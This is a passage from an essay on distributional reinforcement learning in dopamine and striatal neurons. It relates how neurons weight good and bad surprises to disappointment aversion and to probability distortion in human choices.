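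The rule also predicts that neurons that react more steeply to good surprises will have higher estimates, and Dabney and colleagues found a strong correlation of this kind. This is the study's best evidence for the link between unequal weights and learned values, because random variation in the switching points alone wouldn't produce it.

On average across the neurons, good surprises had 0.48 of the total weight, close to an even split. This corresponds to a β of about 0.08. A learner with that β would value X at about 58, barely below its average. So the study supports unequal weights in individual neurons but gives little evidence of disappointment aversion in the animal.

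Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested the idea in the mouse striatum. Mice learned that some odours predicted exactly 4 microlitres of liquid and others an even chance of 2 or 6. Activity across nearly 14,000 recorded neurons differed between the safe and risky odours, although their average reward was the same. Of the two main types of striatal neuron, D1 neurons mostly represented the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower end. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted information about risk but not about average reward.

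The animals' behaviour didn't show the same distinction. A mouse with a β of 1 and linear utility would value the risky odour at 3.3 microlitres, well below the safe odour's 4, but the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. Licking is a crude measure of value, so a small preference could have gone undetected. Still, the mice showed no sign of treating good and bad outcomes unequally, although they had the means to do so. Lowet and colleagues also note that other researchers have explained the 2020 dopamine data differently, and that some doubt the brain represents reward distributions at all.

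It is also unclear where the asymmetry arises. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* places it in how dopamine neurons signal errors, not in how strongly later cells respond to those signals. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* treats signaling and response as separable, and reports that cells also differ in how fast their estimates change after good and bad surprises. The source doesn't matter for the convergence theorem, which depends only on the combined effect. For example, if a neuron signals a shortfall 1.5 times as strongly as an equal excess, and the next cell responds twice as strongly to shortfalls, then 1 + β is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

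### Does a population of neurons have one β?

Suppose one group of cells learns twice as much from good surprises and another learns twice as much from bad ones. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes two ways the brain might combine them. Both groups may learn from errors measured against one combined value, or each group may learn from errors measured against its own value.

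In the first case, the combined value follows the learning rule with a single β if values don't fade over time. The two groups' weights add up to 3 on each side, so β is 0. In the second case, one group learns values with a β of −1/2 and the other with a β of 1. If the brain then averages the two groups' values, the result doesn't fit Gul's model for any β. The table shows this for a chance of winning a prize with utility 1.

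| Chance of winning | Group with β = 1 | Group with β = −1/2 | Average of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.883 |

The average of the optimistic and pessimistic learners' estimates is too high for the long shot and too low for the near-certainty. If each group weighted its favoured side ten times as heavily as the other, the averages for 10% and 90% chances would be 0.27 and 0.73. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt found that students' choices erred in the same direction, with β rising as the better outcome became more likely. I don't know of any recordings that show the brain averaging in this way, but a mixture of optimistic and pessimistic learners could produce what looks like distorted probabilities.

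Recent results complicate the picture of two opposed groups. In *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons* (Daw, Cao and colleagues, 2026), mice learned to tell a cue that predicted reward from one that didn't. D1 neurons became more selective in step with the animals' behaviour, while D2 neurons changed only modestly, and their changes weren't linked to behaviour. This is a weaker role for D2 neurons than a simple two-sided account suggests, though Lowet and colleagues' model does predict that D1 neurons learn about rewards sooner. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* raises another difficulty, since the two types have opposite effects on action but tend to be active together.

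### From learned values to choices

The convergence theorem is about repeated experience, but most of the evidence for disappointment aversion comes from gambles that experimenters describe in words. Someone who reads about an 80% chance of $4,000 has no past results to build an estimate from. She might imagine the outcomes one after another and react to each, in which case the rule could still apply, but only if she imagined them in the right proportions. Or she might have picked up a habit of caution from other risks, though neither idea follows from the theorem.

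Learners also usually see only a few outcomes. A learner with β at 1, a step of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 45 ends at about 46.6 if she sees 0, then 60, then 120, and at about 42.6 if she sees them in reverse order. Until the steps become small, her estimate depends on the most recent outcomes as well as on β.

Experiments on human learning have found biases towards both good and bad news. Beggs cites a 2015 experiment by Camelia Kuhnen in which losses made people's beliefs too pessimistic. But Germain Lefebvre and colleagues reported in 2017 that people learned more from results that beat their expectations than from results that fell short, which in the rule means a negative β and elation seeking. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues then found that for options people had turned down, bad results had more influence than good ones. People may therefore learn most from results that suggest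 they chose well. This differs from a taste for elation, and no single β can describe it for both chosen and rejected options.

When someone learns more from bad surprises than from good ones, this may be an error rather than a preference. A learner who values X at 45 but feels no disappointment will keep choosing a sure 50 over it, forgoing an average of 10 units of utility each time.

*Learning with Misattribution of Reference Dependence* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong, 2022) analyses a person who feels disappointment but mistakes it for a fault in the option itself. For example, a diner who expected a superb meal and got a good one might remember the food as mediocre. If such people are loss averse, they become too pessimistic about options whose outcomes vary and tend to give up on worthwhile ones. Someone who learns this way and also allows for disappointment when she chooses will count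 the disappointment twice.
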